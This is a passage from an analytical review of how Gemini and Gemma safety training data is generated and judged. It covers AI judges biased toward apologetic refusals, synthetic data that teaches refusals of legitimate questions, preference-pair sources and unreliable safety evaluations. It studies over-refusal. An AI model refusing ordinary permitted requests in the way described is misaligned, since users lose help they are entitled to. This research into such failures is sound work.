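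That figure is the worst case, and the effect was smaller for other judges and features. But it concerns apologies, which often open the refusals that safety training produces. A judge with this bias would rate "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" above an equally safe but more useful answer. The bias would do the most damage in a critic, because a critic's grades feed directly into the reward.

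Larger judges were not consistently more resistant, and some smaller ones did better on particular features, so a newer and larger Gemini judge may still have the problem. By contrast, the position bias that Lee and colleagues measured was weakest in their largest model.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined the verdicts of several judges into a jury. Juries were more robust than single judges and agreed more with people, but even the best jury remained sensitive to irrelevant features. A jury helps most when its members make different mistakes. The judges in Google's automated red teaming are all Gemini models, so they may well share a bias toward Gemini's own way of declining requests.

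*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI labels as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer a response. On that view, more labels reduce random error but don't remove a bias the labels share. If an AI judge rates apologies too highly, for example, a model trained on more of its labels would learn that preference more reliably. The review cites recent work on using a small set of good human labels to correct a large set of biased AI labels, which seems a sensible use of the human raters Google already employs.

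### How generated data can cause over-refusal

*Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's system for generating safety data from a written policy. The paper explains that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples writes what its training taught it to consider unsafe, which may differ from the policy the developer wants to enforce.

One of IBM's sample policies forbids a tourism assistant from recommending a brewery in a place that prohibits alcohol. Most models wouldn't classify that recommendation as unsafe, so a general request for unsafe queries would rarely produce a question that asks for one. Training can also make it harder for a model to write malicious queries. The open models IBM used had this difficulty with some kinds of harm, and IBM's earlier system, which didn't use a policy, produced harmless queries instead without any warning.

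Harmless queries are a problem because the system treats every query as harmful and writes a refusal for it. Suppose a model writes 10,000 queries on weapons, and 2,000 of them are ordinary questions about history or hunting law. Without a filter, the training data would contain 2,000 examples of refusing a legitimate question. A judge that checked only whether responses were safe would not flag these refusals.

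IBM's system filters both queries and responses. A model writes queries from the policy and a few examples, and the system removes near-duplicates. A separate safety model, Granite Guardian, then keeps only the queries it classifies as unsafe. Another step writes the responses, using a list of what the policy allows a response to contain, and Granite Guardian removes any unsafe ones. Baracaldo and colleagues compared the new system with the old one and noticed that the new one removed benign queries that resembled malicious ones.

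They give no figures for this comparison. They also trained LoRA adapters (small add-ons to a model) on the data and report success, but don't publish violation or refusal rates. Their explanation of over-refusal is convincing and comes from people who build such systems, but it still needs to be tested with measurements.

The filter also discards harmless questions that look dangerous. Training a model on those questions, paired with full answers, could teach it to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones. The Gemini Team uses automated red teaming to find such questions.

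Another possible way to reduce false refusals is to include the reasons for a refusal in the training data. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) proposes this and tests it by fine-tuning models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests include a rationale in one version of the data but not in the other, which isolates the effect of the reasoning. Google has published no such comparison for its chain-of-thought recipes.

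### Whose responses a model learns from

According to the Gemma reports, a larger teacher model supplied many of the responses used in Gemma's post-training. In *More is Less* (2025), researchers at three American universities tested how the source of responses affects safety under one method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Pairs made only from the model's own responses gave significantly better safety than pairs that included responses from stronger models. Responses from several models did help on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

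The researchers' explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses were too easy to tell apart when they came from different models. If a polished model writes every preferred response and a clumsy one writes every rejected response, the student can learn the polished style and ignore the difference in safety. When one model writes both, style is a much weaker clue, so the student has to learn from the content.

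This result fits Gemini 2.5's preference data, where Google samples a range of the model's own responses, better than it fits Gemma's distillation. Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher without using rejected responses, so the model can't take the same shortcut. The result would matter for Gemma if Google also used teacher responses as the preferred half of preference pairs, but it is unclear from the reports whether it did.

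*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares fine-tuning on text from people, from one model and from several models, using general instructions rather than safety data. Most responses to harmful questions remained well written and fairly harmless. The exceptions included several harmful but low-quality responses from models trained on human text, so human data did not guarantee safety. Training on the output of a single small model appeared especially risky. Of the responses from all versions of one medium-sized Llama model that the researchers placed in their "danger zone", 44.2% came from the version trained this way.

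The two papers' findings about using a single source may seem to conflict because the papers tested different things. In *More is Less*, the single source was the model being trained, which wrote both halves of each pair. The risky source in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* was a separate model, smaller than the student that imitated its text. Gemma's teachers are larger than their students, so this second result gives only mild cause for concern about Gemma.

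### Repeated runs and incoherent answers

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that five models trained in similar ways on the same dataset varied in harmfulness. If researchers train only one model on each of two datasets, a small difference in harmfulness between the models could therefore be due to chance. The paper also found that counting refusals is not enough, because a model that refuses most harmful requests may give very toxic answers to the few it accepts.

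A model can also look safe because it has stopped making sense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes examples of fine-tuned models that answered dangerous questions incoherently, and an automatic judge did not rate these answers reliably. A garbled answer may contain alarming words but no usable instructions, or it may pass as harmless only because the model can no longer answer anything. Experiments on safety data therefore also need to measure the model's ordinary abilities.

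### Applying the results to Gemini and Gemma

The experiments with the fullest results used Gopher, Anthropic's models and PaLM 2. Some of their findings are probably too pessimistic for Gemini because of differences in scale. Bai and colleagues found, on 438 test comparisons, that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless response, and that step-by-step reasoning helped further. A current Gemini model should recognise an obvious violation more reliably than PaLM 2 did in 2023. It may not be more resistant to apologetic wording, because that resistance did not improve consistently with size.

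Differences in policy are harder to adjust for. The raters in Google's experiment decided whether a response was harmless, while Gemini has to follow a detailed policy and avoid needless refusals, so the 88% harmless rate can't be converted into a rate of violations under that policy. A model that scored well with those raters might also do badly on Google's test of helpfulness.

People supply the preferences for Gemini 2.5's reward model, so the success of AI-labelled pairs is also weak evidence about that part of its training. The tests of revised responses and direct scoring are closer to the methods Google describes.

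The amount of generated data also matters. Safety examples made up 10% of the training data in *Think Before Refusal* and about 73% of the supervised data in Constitutional AI. A flaw that barely affects a model at 10% could dominate its behaviour at 73%, particularly if the flaw is a tendency to refuse. Google doesn't publish the share for any Gemini or Gemma model.

Outside researchers could fill part of this gap for Gemma, because anyone can download its weights. They could fine-tune copies of one pretrained Gemma model on the same general data and adversarial queries, varying only whether people, a larger teacher model or Gemma itself wrote the safety responses. Each version would need several training runs, and human raters would have to check for safety violations and refusals of harmless requests, and rate the quality of ordinary answers. The results would show how Gemma responds to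 each kind of data, but not what effect Google's own data had.
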